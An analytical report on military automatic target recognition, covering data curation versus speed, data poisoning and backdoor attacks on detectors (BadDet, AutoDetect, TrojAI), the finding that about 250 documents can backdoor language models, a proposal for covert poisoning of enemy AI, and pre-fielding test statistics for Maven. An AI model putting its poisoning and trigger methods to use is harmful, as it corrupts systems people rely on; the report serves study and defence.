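The case for speed is strongest when combat changes faster than a team can curate data, because careful work then produces a model that is accurate for earlier conditions. ATRNet-STAR, for example, took nearly two years to make. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a cat-and-mouse contest between Ukraine's drone operators and Russian jamming. Even that contest can affect a detector, because a drone that sends its video through a fibre-optic cable avoids the interference that jamming adds to a radio signal. Its pictures may therefore look different from those in the archive.

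Suppose a model trained on curated data is 90% accurate in conditions like those in its training set, but the data is six months old when the model enters service. A model trained on uncurated data is 80% accurate by the same measure, and its data is one month old. If accuracy falls by *d* percentage points for each month the data ages, the curated model starts at 90 − 6*d* and the uncurated one at 80 − *d*.

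| Points lost per month (*d*) | Curated model | Uncurated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 79% |
| 2 | 78% | 78% |
| 3 | 72% | 77% |

The models perform equally well when *d* is 2, the 10-point difference in quality divided by the five-month difference in age. When *d* is higher, the fresher model performs better.

The comparison favours speed more if the command keeps retraining. Suppose it replaces the uncurated model every month and the curated one every six months. The uncurated model's data is then 1.5 months old on average, compared with nine months for the curated model's, and the two models tie at a *d* of only 1.33.

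The result depends on *d*, however, and public figures for how fast a fielded detector loses accuracy are hard to find. Accuracy probably doesn't fall by the same amount each month. It may hold steady until the enemy issues new camouflage or the command changes its cameras, then drop sharply. If one such change happens each year, at a random time, there is a 5 in 12 chance that it happens in the five months that only the fresher data covers. The curated model would still be more accurate on average unless the change lowered its accuracy by more than 24 points.

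The calculation also assumes that both models lose accuracy at the same rate. A team that curates well picks images from many seasons and sites, so its model may lose less accuracy when conditions change. Wrong labels may also speed up the decline. When Fu and colleagues added label errors to MSTAR, accuracy fell more steeply with angle as the share of wrong labels rose. If the uncurated model loses 3 points a month and the curated one loses 1.5, the curated model starts at 81% and the uncurated one at 77%.

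Newer data helps only if it shows the new conditions. If the command is about to switch to a near-vertical sensor, last month's oblique footage is hardly better than last year's.

### Do fresh images bring fresh errors?

Labeling errors are likely to concentrate on whatever has just changed. Analysts have had the least practice with a new type of camouflage, and software trained on older images will miss much of it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but it shows why a team should not let the current model label the next training set on its own.

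Suppose the enemy hides 100 launchers under a new kind of netting and the current model finds 45. A reviewer in a hurry checks only the boxes the model drew and approves all 45. The other 55 are labeled as background in the new training set. If the found and missed launchers look alike, a model that learns these labels perfectly will give each one a score of 0.45, just below an alert threshold of 0.5. The retrained model could then miss nearly all of them, including those the old one found.

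In the earlier calculation, the uncurated model led by 5 points when accuracy fell by 3 points a month. The lead disappears if errors in the new labels cut that model's starting accuracy from 80% to 75%.

The command could instead curate a small, recent set of the images that matter most. Suppose this produces a model with 88% accuracy from data that is two months old. With a loss of 3 points a month, it starts at 82%, ahead of both other models. The uncurated model would overtake it only if accuracy fell by more than 8 points a month. These numbers are invented too, but Ukraine's week-long updates for its acoustic drone sensors show that quick curation is possible for a narrow task. The need for fresh data is therefore a stronger reason to shorten curation than to skip it.

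### Retraining in the field

Both sides in Ukraine are now organising a steady supply of new data. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine has opened its platform to British companies. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) that Russia's defence ministry has announced a platform that gives drone developers combat data for training AI, and that more than 40 organisations have joined it. The number of members is little evidence of the quality of the data or how often anyone retrains a model with it.

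Some developers want to move retraining closer to the front. Thomas (2026) reported in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones. In federated training, each unit trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model's adjustable numbers. A central server combines the changes, so units don't have to send hours of secret video over a jammed connection. *Une startup soutenue par l'OTAN développe des modèles d'IA légers*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, describes a NATO-backed company whose small models run on the drones themselves and can update there as conditions change.

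Local updates could shorten the delay from months to days, but they leave little time to check labels. If the drone's own detections serve as the labels, every mistake becomes a training example. Federated training also makes such mistakes harder to trace, because the central team never sees the images.

Retraining can also make a model worse at what it already does well. Zhou and colleagues describe the difficulty of adding new target types without "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new examples overwrites what the model learned from old ones. A launcher detector updated only with winter footage may get worse at finding launchers in summer. Developers can reduce this by mixing older images into each update, so even a force with plenty of fresh video needs a well-kept archive.

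### Can synthetic data fill the gaps?

Synthetic images can show a vehicle from angles that no sensor has recorded. For radar, developers start with a 3D computer model of the vehicle and calculate how pulses would bounce off it. They know which vehicle they put in the scene, so the label is correct. They can also place every vehicle type against every background, which removes the link between launchers and concrete pads.

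Newer methods combine such calculations with generative AI. Zhou and colleagues describe GeoDiff-SAR II, which takes the vehicle's pose and main reflection points from a computer model and uses them to guide an image generator. It can produce images for wide ranges of angles missing from the real data. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* aims to make training images quickly, which matters if a force needs them within days of meeting a new vehicle.

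Simulated radar images still differ from measured ones, and a network may learn the differences. Guo and colleagues reported a similar failure with damaged buildings, where a model learned to recognise the pasted images rather than the damage. Zhou and colleagues warn that the usual measures of image quality often don't show whether a generated image is useful for training. The direct test is to train on synthetic images and measure accuracy on real ones. SAMPLE, a public American dataset, contains matched pairs of real and simulated images, but its test set has only 539 pairs. Its training and test angles also differ by just a few degrees, so it can't show how well simulation works when the difference is large.

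Synthetic data is most useful when developers know what has changed. If the command is about to buy a satellite that looks down at 60°, developers can simulate known launchers at that angle before the satellite is in orbit. They can't simulate a new kind of netting until someone has found a launcher under it and worked out what the netting is made of.

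## Can an enemy corrupt the training data?

An enemy with access to the files can alter images or labels, and one without access can still place decoys where drones will film them. The practical harm is less clear. In a Dutch experiment with military vehicles, an attack on the training images had little effect until it altered about 30% of them. No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed a battlefield case. The danger is greater when a force in a hurry uses data or models from outside its own networks.

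### What kinds of attack are there?

The simplest attack is to change labels. An enemy who can edit the archive, or recruit someone who can, needs little technical skill to change "launcher" to "fuel tanker". The labeling errors that Fu and colleagues planted between lookalikes show how much damage this can do, and an attacker who chose the images carefully could do similar damage with far fewer changes. For example, deleting the labels on most of the netted launchers could make the model miss netted launchers altogether, though a second annotator checking those images might spot the missing labels.

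In a clean-label attack, the enemy leaves the labels correct but slightly alters the images so that the model learns the wrong features. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, consider this more realistic than changing labels, because the attacker needs access only to the raw images. The alterations must be too faint for people to notice but strong enough to affect training, and achieving both usually takes some knowledge of the model. The April 2026 speckle experiment shows how much harm correctly labelled but altered images can do, although every training image in that experiment was altered.

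To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images, usually with a false label, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. It can then perform normally on any test set without the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to BadNets, an early study in which a simple visual mark could make a model misread a stop sign. Later researchers used triggers that are almost invisible, and others that are ordinary objects, such as a red car. The attacker has to reach the training data and then, perhaps years later, get the trigger in front of the sensor.

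People often confuse backdoors with tricks that fool a clean model. In a well-known experiment, stickers on a stop sign made a model read it as a speed-limit sign. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, uses this experiment to illustrate how a trigger could work, but the researchers who ran it had not tampered with the model's training data. Guarding an archive of training data does not protect a force against this kind of trick.

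### Decoys that enter the archive

Even if the launcher command secures its servers, the enemy still controls what the command's drones see. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written by a committee advising the US Air Force, warns that camouflage, concealment and deception can poison training data even when cyber defences hold. The sensor works properly and the image is genuine, but the analyst draws the wrong conclusion from it.

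An enemy can corrupt a large share of the training examples of a target with relatively few decoys. Suppose the archive shows 400 real launchers and the enemy puts out 100 convincing decoys. If analysts label them all as launchers, a fifth of the launchers in the training set are fake, even if launchers appear in only a tiny fraction of the archive. If the decoys have canvas sides, the model learns that canvas sides also indicate a launcher, and it will keep flagging decoys as launchers during the war. Repeated frames make the problem worse if a rushed team leaves them in, because a drone may circle one decoy for an hour and record many nearly identical images of it.

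An enemy could also create a spurious correlation on purpose. It could park its launchers on concrete pads throughout peacetime and move them off when war starts. Every label would be correct and every image real, so a check for altered files would find nothing.

However, the enemy doesn't know which footage the command will train on or how analysts will label it. If analysts recognise a decoy and label it as one, it gives the model a useful example of something that isn't a launcher. Public measurements of how decoys in a training set affect a model are hard to find. The committee recommended that the Air Force study this kind of attack, in which the enemy never breaks into a network. It also judged the benchmark datasets used in most research on attacks inadequate for simulating operational data.

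### The Dutch experiment with military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, wanted to know whether a backdoor attack that works on everyday photographs would also work on a military object detector. Public datasets of military vehicles are scarce, so they built one, MilCivVeh, from online pictures. It has 1,456 images and 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank.

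They tested a version of an attack called BadDet, which adds a small coloured patch to some training images and changes their labels to "military truck". If the attack works, the detector later classifies other vehicles as military trucks whenever the patch is in view. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The team tried nine patch sizes on two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, and the ranges below cover all nine.

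| Detector | Training images poisoned | F1 on clean test images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 94% | |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77–86% | 17–29% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62–75% | 35–52% |
| YOLOv10 | None | 95% | |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 88–92% | 5–10% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 80–86% | 17–39% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 65–77% | 37–50% |

A good backdoor leaves performance on clean images almost unchanged. This one lowered the detectors' F1 by at least 8 points at the 30% rate and far more at 40%, so a team with a correctly labelled test set would probably notice. The detectors also mistook clean images for trucks about as often as patched ones, and sometimes more often. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the false labels caused most of the harm and the patch very little. If so, the attack mainly added label noise, which an enemy could do more easily without a patch.

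BadDet reported higher success rates on two standard datasets of everyday photographs, 49% and 76%, with 30% of the images poisoned. But poisoning that large a share seems out of reach for most attackers. On Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform, which has 5 million annotated frames, it would mean poisoning 1.5 million.

The team then looked for a way to detect patched images before training. Most existing methods did poorly, so the team designed its own, AutoDetect. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds familiar scenes well but strange patches badly. AutoDetect slides a small window across the image, finds where the rebuilding error is largest, and flags the image if that error is unusually high for a clean picture. The team needed only 99 clean images, few enough to check by hand, to establish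 the usual error for MilCivVeh.

Each score below is the probability that a method rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. COCO and VOC2007 contain everyday photographs. The figures for TRACE come from its own developers.

| Method | COCO | VOC2007 | MilCivVeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| TRACE | 0.92 | 0.94 | Not tested |
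| PAD | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| PaDiM | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

AutoDetect is poor at detecting small patches. With its standard window of 25 by 25 pixels, it did no better than guessing on patches of 10 by 10 pixels in COCO, and shrinking the window to match raised the score only to 0.63. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model effectively. But in their tests on YOLOv10 with 30% of the images poisoned, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate, 39%. The false labels may have contributed more to that result than the patch did, but the result still doesn't justify ignoring small patches.

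Half the images in these tests contained a patch, which makes detection look more useful than it would be on a mostly clean archive. On VOC2007, AutoDetect classified 95% of images correctly. If it caught 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, then in an archive of 100,000 images with 100 poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 4,995 clean ones. Fewer than one in fifty flagged images would be poisoned. The tool could still help, because checking about 5,000 images by hand is far less work than checking 100,000.

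The team also added its patches digitally, mostly to pictures taken from the ground. Nobody knows yet whether a painted panel on a real vehicle, filmed from a drone, would poison a model as effectively or be as easy to detect. AutoDetect was designed for patches and can't be expected to find changed labels or decoys.

### Does a large archive dilute the poison?

Research on language models suggests that a big archive may offer much less protection than it would if an attacker had to corrupt 30% of the data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment with models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than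 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Wrong labels do harm when they outnumber right ones among examples that look alike. A rare trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned examples, so no amount of clean text contradicts what the model learns about it. The same reasoning should apply to a patch or paint pattern that appears nowhere else in an image archive.

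The number 250 does not apply to images, though. At the 20% rate, the Dutch team poisoned nearly 300 images at most, and the attack succeeded no more than 10% of the time. Images are probably harder to poison this way because a patch's appearance changes with distance, angle and light, while a phrase is identical each time it appears. Producing gibberish is also a simpler failure than calling a tank a truck.

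But the Dutch result doesn't show that an attacker always needs a large share either, because Liezenga and colleagues changed the share of poisoned images and never the size of the dataset. We can't tell from their experiment whether an attacker would need to poison 300,000 images in an archive of a million or only a few thousand. To find out, someone would have to hold the number of poisoned images constant while adding clean ones, as the language-model researchers did with documents. Until then, a command shouldn't count on the size of its archive to protect it.

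The finding applies more directly to the language models that the Pentagon has considered training on classified reports. For these models, the equivalent of 250 poisoned documents would be a few hundred planted reports in an archive of millions.

### Can anyone find a backdoor in a finished model?

Many forces will buy a model or start from a free one, and never see the data it was trained on. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, set up the TrojAI programme in 2019 with this situation in mind. Research teams received a finished model and had to judge whether it contained a backdoor. NIST, the US standards agency, helped test their detectors on collections of clean and backdoored models, first image classifiers and later also object detectors, language models and cybersecurity tools. From 2022, the programme also looked for ways to repair backdoored models.

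The teams developed two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's adjustable numbers. It is quick but works best on small models and when there are similar models to compare. Trigger inversion searches backwards from the model for an input pattern that would set off a hidden fault. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful method, especially as models grew.

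Detection worked fairly well in the early image rounds. In the third round, a combination of several teams' detectors had an average loss of 0.148, calculated with the same −ln formula used in training. That is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 86% every time. The best single team's detectors had a loss about 0.08 higher, equivalent to around 79%.

Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models, and Reese and colleagues consider the known methods computationally infeasible for today's largest language models. The programme's teams could weaken a backdoor, but they couldn't be certain of removing it without damaging the model.

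Clean models can also have weaknesses that behave like backdoors. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grass. An attacker could use grass as a trigger, even though nobody tampered with the training data. The launcher detector's reliance on concrete pads is the same kind of weakness, and an enemy can exploit it without altering the archive.

Such weaknesses may explain some of the programme's false alarms. In the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The testers suspected that these models had natural weaknesses but did not confirm it. In some rounds, the misjudged models had undergone more adversarial training, which uses deliberately manipulated inputs to make a model more robust. Hardening a model this way may therefore make a detector more likely to flag it.

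If only 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, a false alarm rate of 7% means most flagged models will be clean. A buyer still shouldn't dismiss those models as harmless, because an enemy can also exploit weaknesses that arose naturally.

### How would an enemy reach the data?

The main reason to doubt that an enemy could poison the data is that military archives sit on closed networks. The National Academies committee found that most published attacks on AI assume free access to the model, and that ordinary protections make such attacks unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems. It thought a conventional break-in might be a larger risk. Liezenga and colleagues add that choosing a patch and a poisoning rate takes trial and error, which an outsider could hardly carry out on the real model.

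Closed networks can be breached. On 3 December, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) described a reported data breach of Cloud One, the service's cloud-computing platform. A breach is not evidence of poisoning, because an intruder who can copy files can't necessarily change them unnoticed. But the National Academies committee warned that an enemy can work out how to make a model fail just by seeing its training data. For example, an enemy could train its own detector on a copy of the launcher archive and discover how much that detector relies on concrete pads.

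An enemy has more opportunities to corrupt data that comes from outside the network. Hershkovitz points out that defence agencies often adapt public models for their own use, so an enemy can influence a classified model without entering a classified network. A rushed team takes this risk when it starts from a model trained on civilian photographs. In the BadNets study, backdoors survived when developers retrained the model for a new task.

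Scraped pictures carry a similar risk, since anyone can publish a photograph with a false caption. Purchased footage is only as trustworthy as its source, which is undisclosed for Enabled Intelligence's Ukrainian drone video. The reliability of an ally's data, such as the frames on Avengers Labs, depends on the ally's checks. Nothing public suggests that anyone has poisoned either collection. Captured data deserves the most suspicion, because the enemy recorded it and may have meant it to be found. A record of provenance would help in all these cases, but a hurried team may not have time to ask for one.

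Fast retraining adds to the problem because a model updated every week learns from whatever the enemy staged the week before. The National Academies committee recommended keeping training data separate from operational networks, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the other, but acknowledged that this conflicts with near-real-time updates. It called the risk "an inherent trade-off" of retraining on operational data that includes the enemy's input.

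Decoys are probably the most likely form of poisoning for a well-guarded archive, since an enemy can use them without access to it. A dishonest insider could do more harm but is harder to recruit. If a model is built largely from outside material, a poisoned public model or dataset is the greater worry.

There is little real-world evidence to check this against. Hershkovitz presents four prominent cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in 2016; attacks on Wikipedia and the image collection LAION; the Russian-linked Pravda network, which spreads material that language models may absorb; and a research study that corrupted data for a model recommending doses of the drug warfarin. None comes from a battlefield, but this is only weak evidence that battlefield poisoning hasn't happened, because a victim could mistake it for ordinary distribution shift, and both sides would have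 reasons to keep it secret.

### Poisoning as a military strategy

Some analysts expect states to try to corrupt an enemy's data. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption possible as a military strategy, which may also affect civilian uses of data. They note that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems that support military decisions. An enemy could corrupt the data these systems learn from or the data they read in use. False reports are easier to clean up if a model has only read them and hasn't been trained on them.

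Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, has proposed that the United States covertly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI. His article, *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), appeared in Articles of War, a West Point forum on the law of war. The operations he proposed would need a presidential finding and notice to Congress. They would aim to make enemy models more likely to misidentify American equipment, and to make enemy commanders distrust the models enough to fall back on slower human judgement.

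Conti calls poisoning cheap and scalable, but also says that the surest way to deliver it, through a compromised engineer inside the enemy's programme, is the hardest and riskiest. Recruiting such a person is neither cheap nor easy to repeat. Conti acknowledges that rivals are building defences and could retaliate, and that the United States is especially exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

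The law offers little guidance on data poisoning, because most of it would happen before a war. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the legal scholar Samuel White wrote that the law of armed conflict can govern poisoning once fighting has begun but rarely applies to peacetime preparations. White also warned that civilian and military systems share data, so the damage may spread well beyond its target. Peacetime poisoning might still break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. According to Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, that depends far more on what the attacker intends the corruption to achieve than on whether the data is public or private.

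The proposal's weakest point is that the United States might not be able to control what a corrupted system does. Conti wants triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, but concedes that a corrupted system might harm civilians and that its owner could blame the United States. In the Dutch experiment, the poisoned detectors made as many mistakes on some clean images as on patched ones. An enemy targeting model with the same fault might fail to target an American tank, but it might also mistake a bus for a tank.

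## Can testing before fielding show how reliable the model is?

A short test can show that a model is unreliable, but showing that it is reliable takes far more data. If a launcher detector misses four launchers in ten, a trial with 20 confirmed launchers will almost certainly reveal the problem. To show that a detector misses fewer than one in a hundred, testers need about 300 launchers for each combination of terrain, weather and sensor. Few commands have access to that many. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024.

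### What does an independent test need?

A test set drawn from the launcher archive shares the training set's faults, such as the missing labels on netted launchers and the link between launchers and concrete pads. The test score is a fair estimate of how the model would do on more archive images, but the command wants to know how it will do next month over new ground.

Held-out archive images can still reveal attacks that push performance below the required level, as the National Academies committee pointed out. But testing on these images can't rule out a backdoor, because nobody can test every possible trigger. The committee suggested that testers deliberately make the model fail, using a simulated backdoor, and check whether the monitoring software detects the failure.

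The easiest improvement is to split the archive by mission, place and sensor instead of at random. The team puts whole missions into the test set and keeps one region and one sensor out of training. The score may then fall sharply, as it did on new scenes in Shaya's radar experiments. Testing the new missions, region and sensor separately helps because a single combined test wouldn't show which change lowered the score. The team can't do any of this if it has lost the record of which flight each image came from.

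A better split does not fix wrong labels, which can make the worse of two detectors score higher. The team therefore needs to confirm what the test images show, using a second sensor, a later picture or a captured vehicle. Testing only on confirmed launchers can still overstate recall, because the launchers that are easiest to confirm are often the easiest to see. Suppose the test images show 140 launchers in the open and 60 under netting, and the team confirms 130 of those in the open but only 10 of those under netting. A detector that finds 95% of launchers in the open and 40% of those under netting would find 91% of the confirmed launchers but only 79% of all 200.

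The surest method is to collect separate test data by placing vehicles and flying over them. A military exercise can provide this data, since its organisers know where every vehicle is and can count the ones the model missed. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon to develop the Maven Smart System. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported at least ten rounds of experiments since late 2020. But exercises rely on friendly crews, who may not hide a launcher the way the enemy does.

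Testers also have to decide which claim about the model to test. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) criticises debates about military AI for neglecting a method long used in defence and other safety-critical fields, which is to judge a system against a specific claim that a test could disprove. For the launcher detector, the claim might be that it finds at least 85% of launchers of two named types in daylight drone video of open country, with no more than five false alarms per 100 square kilometres. If the command later wants to use the detector over forest, the team has a new claim to test.

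### Maven's published accuracy

In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry date these figures to 2024 and call them the most recent public test data. Bloomberg reported them early that year. A pro-Russian article, *Project Maven* (2024), quotes Bloomberg's report as describing tank identification, with Maven's accuracy falling to 30% on a snowy day. *We want to use it for everything* instead links accuracy below 30% to deserts where the weather can abruptly change the landscape. The published accounts don't give a full breakdown by weather.

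They also leave out the number of images, the false alarm rate and what counted as a correct answer. If Maven and the analysts each judged just 100 images, the 24-point gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 60% average depends heavily on the mix of conditions. If a tenth of the images showed snow, Maven scored about 63% on the rest and would have scored 47% on a test set with snow in half the images.

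Testing the model against analysts on the same task was good design, because the command would otherwise use analysts. But a less accurate model can still find more tanks by searching more images. Suppose satellite images show 1,000 tanks and analysts have time to search only a tenth of the images. They would find about 84 tanks, while Maven, searching all the images, would find about 600. Whether the additional detections are worth having depends on how many false alarms Maven also produces.

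Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, published more figures in a 2026 book on Maven. Two reviews, Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) and The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026), repeat some of them. The figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend.

| Setting | Published result | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Precision below 50% | Kraus |
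| Afghanistan | 70% success | Not defined | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines, models from Afghanistan | 30% success | Not defined | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Ukraine, long after fielding | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre | Density of false alarms | *Point, click, destroy* |
| 18th Airborne Corps evaluations, 2024 | 60%, against 84% for analysts | Correct identifications | Kane and Chaudhry |

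The drop in the Philippines came from a change of background, from dusty yellow ground to thick green jungle. A test on held-out Afghan footage would not have revealed it.

Much has been published about Maven since 2024, but almost nothing about its accuracy. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) says the Maven Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since 2024 "by all accounts", but this refers to the platform, not the recognition models that feed it. The best-known measure of the platform's value is that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. This shows how much labour the platform saved, but not how often the models were right. NGA lists accuracy that will "meet or exceed" human performance as one of the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no numbers.

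In 2026 the United States used Maven heavily against Iran, striking about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of its identifications in that campaign were correct. The current models may well be far better than those of 2024, so 60% is not a reliable estimate of Maven's accuracy today. The number of strikes is not evidence of high accuracy either.

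### What a false alarm rate means in practice

When targets are rare, as in the earlier sweep of open country, small differences in the false positive rate have large effects on precision. Suppose a drone's search covers 10,000 objects, 50 of them launchers, and the detector finds 45 of the launchers (90% recall). At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,950 other objects, so its precision is 45 ÷ 145, or 31%. At 3%, it flags about 300 of them, and precision falls to 13%.

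The false-alarm rate can triple without any change in the model. For example, a detector might flag 10% of launcher lookalikes, such as fuel tankers, and one in 2,000 other objects. In a district with 10,000 objects, 950 of them lookalikes, it would raise about 95 false alarms on the lookalikes and five on the rest, a rate of 1%. Near a refinery, where 3,000 of 10,000 objects are lookalikes, it would raise about 300, a rate of 3%. A test set filled with easy objects such as sheds and bare fields could make the same detector look excellent.

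Small tests leave the false-alarm rate very uncertain. If a detector raises one false alarm on 100 test objects, the obvious estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. In the search of 10,000 objects, precision could be anywhere from 8% to 95%.

### How many trials are enough?

Testers need many trials to show that an error rate is low, even if the model makes no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that *p* is below 1% need this chance to be no more than 5% when *p* is exactly 1%. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, they need 299 trials without an error. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the error rate, which gives 300.

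Good models often fail this test. A detector with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. Testers can allow an error or two if they run more trials.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a model with 0.5% errors passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |

The number applies to each condition separately, because success in summer is weak evidence of success in snow. Three sensors, four kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather make 36 combinations, which require 10,764 trials at 299 each. A command could find enough lorries to measure false alarms, but hardly enough launchers to measure misses. If it has 30 confirmed launchers under netting and the detector finds them all, the command can conclude with 95% confidence only that the detector misses fewer than about one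 in ten.

The trials also have to be independent, and frames from one video are not. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of images, *m* is the number of images of each vehicle, and *r* measures how similarly the model performs on images of the same vehicle, from 0 to 1. If a test uses ten frames of each of 30 launchers and *r* is 0.8, its 300 images count as about 37 independent trials. Even if the model makes no errors, that test can only support a claim that the error rate is below about 8%, while 300 independent images could support a claim that it is below about 1%.

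Few target-recognition models come near a 1% error rate, and many uses don't require a rate that low. A detector that only sorts footage for analysts might be useful with a 30% error rate, and a test of about 100 vehicles per condition would measure that rate to within nine percentage points. The larger tests matter when someone proposes to rely on the detector with little checking.

### Who tests the Pentagon's models?

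The Pentagon has less capacity for independent testing than it had at the start of 2025. The office of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether major systems work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by roughly half within seven days. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Responsible AI Office in CDAO has in practice taken on some of the work. It began drawing up clearer test procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order.

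Kane and Chaudhry say the department relies on benchmarks that vendors provide, an arrangement they call "rent-a-bench." A vendor may test honestly and still choose the conditions in which its product does well. A buyer also can't tell whether the vendor has tuned the model to the benchmark.

Congress tried to add capacity through the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which authorised a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for AI oversight. Kane and Chaudhry report that by August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed. The evaluation team was supposed to write a standard framework for assessing models. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways say the Pentagon should fund more testing of AI that contributes to decisions about the use of force, without waiting for that framework.

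NGA started a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models, which is closer to what a launcher detector needs than the Pentagon's work on chatbots. Kane and Chaudhry suggest that MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified evaluations, could form the core of an independent testing system.

Directive 3000.09, the main Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, has demanding language on testing. Its January 2023 text, as quoted by the National Academies committee, requires the operational test office to evaluate whether the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it oversees have met standards for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The aim is "sufficient confidence" that the probability and consequences of failures "have been minimized", but the quoted passage gives no error rate or confidence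 level. The directive also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson considers this phrase vague enough to permit supervision in place of human decisions.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence or recommend targets to people. The directive applies if the command builds its launcher detector into a drone that attacks by itself, but not if the detector puts a box on an analyst's screen and the analyst calls in the strike. A wrong box could still lead to the same strike. The directive is also a department policy, not a statute, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive its testing requirements.

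### Is field use a test in itself?

Supporters of rapid fielding can reply that only real operations show how a model performs against real enemies, and Maven's history gives them some support. Special operators in Somalia found the first models useless and disconnected them. With a contractor's help, they later found that the models could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. Kraus recounts that during one live raid, a model detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

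Ukraine is a stronger example. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to snow or tanks. Manson told Bateman that the Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, using images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. No test before the war could have included pictures of that column. The 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing potential targets to Ukraine by May, with 267 on its busiest day. The results were still mixed two years later, according to a New York Times report that York (2024) summarised in the Kyiv Independent.

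The results of testing before fielding also go out of date. The National Academies committee noted that dirt on a sensor or even an update to its software can shift the data enough to reduce accuracy, and that such shifts are hard to detect.

The tank column provided unusually good feedback because the tanks were numerous and nobody doubted whose they were. Strikes usually provide much less, so even a campaign with 13,000 strikes may produce few usable test results for one kind of target. Suppose 500 of the strikes were on mobile launchers, and investigators later confirmed what one in ten of the destroyed vehicles had been. That would leave 50 confirmed cases across every type of terrain and sensor. If all 50 were launchers, the command could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of such strikes hit something else.

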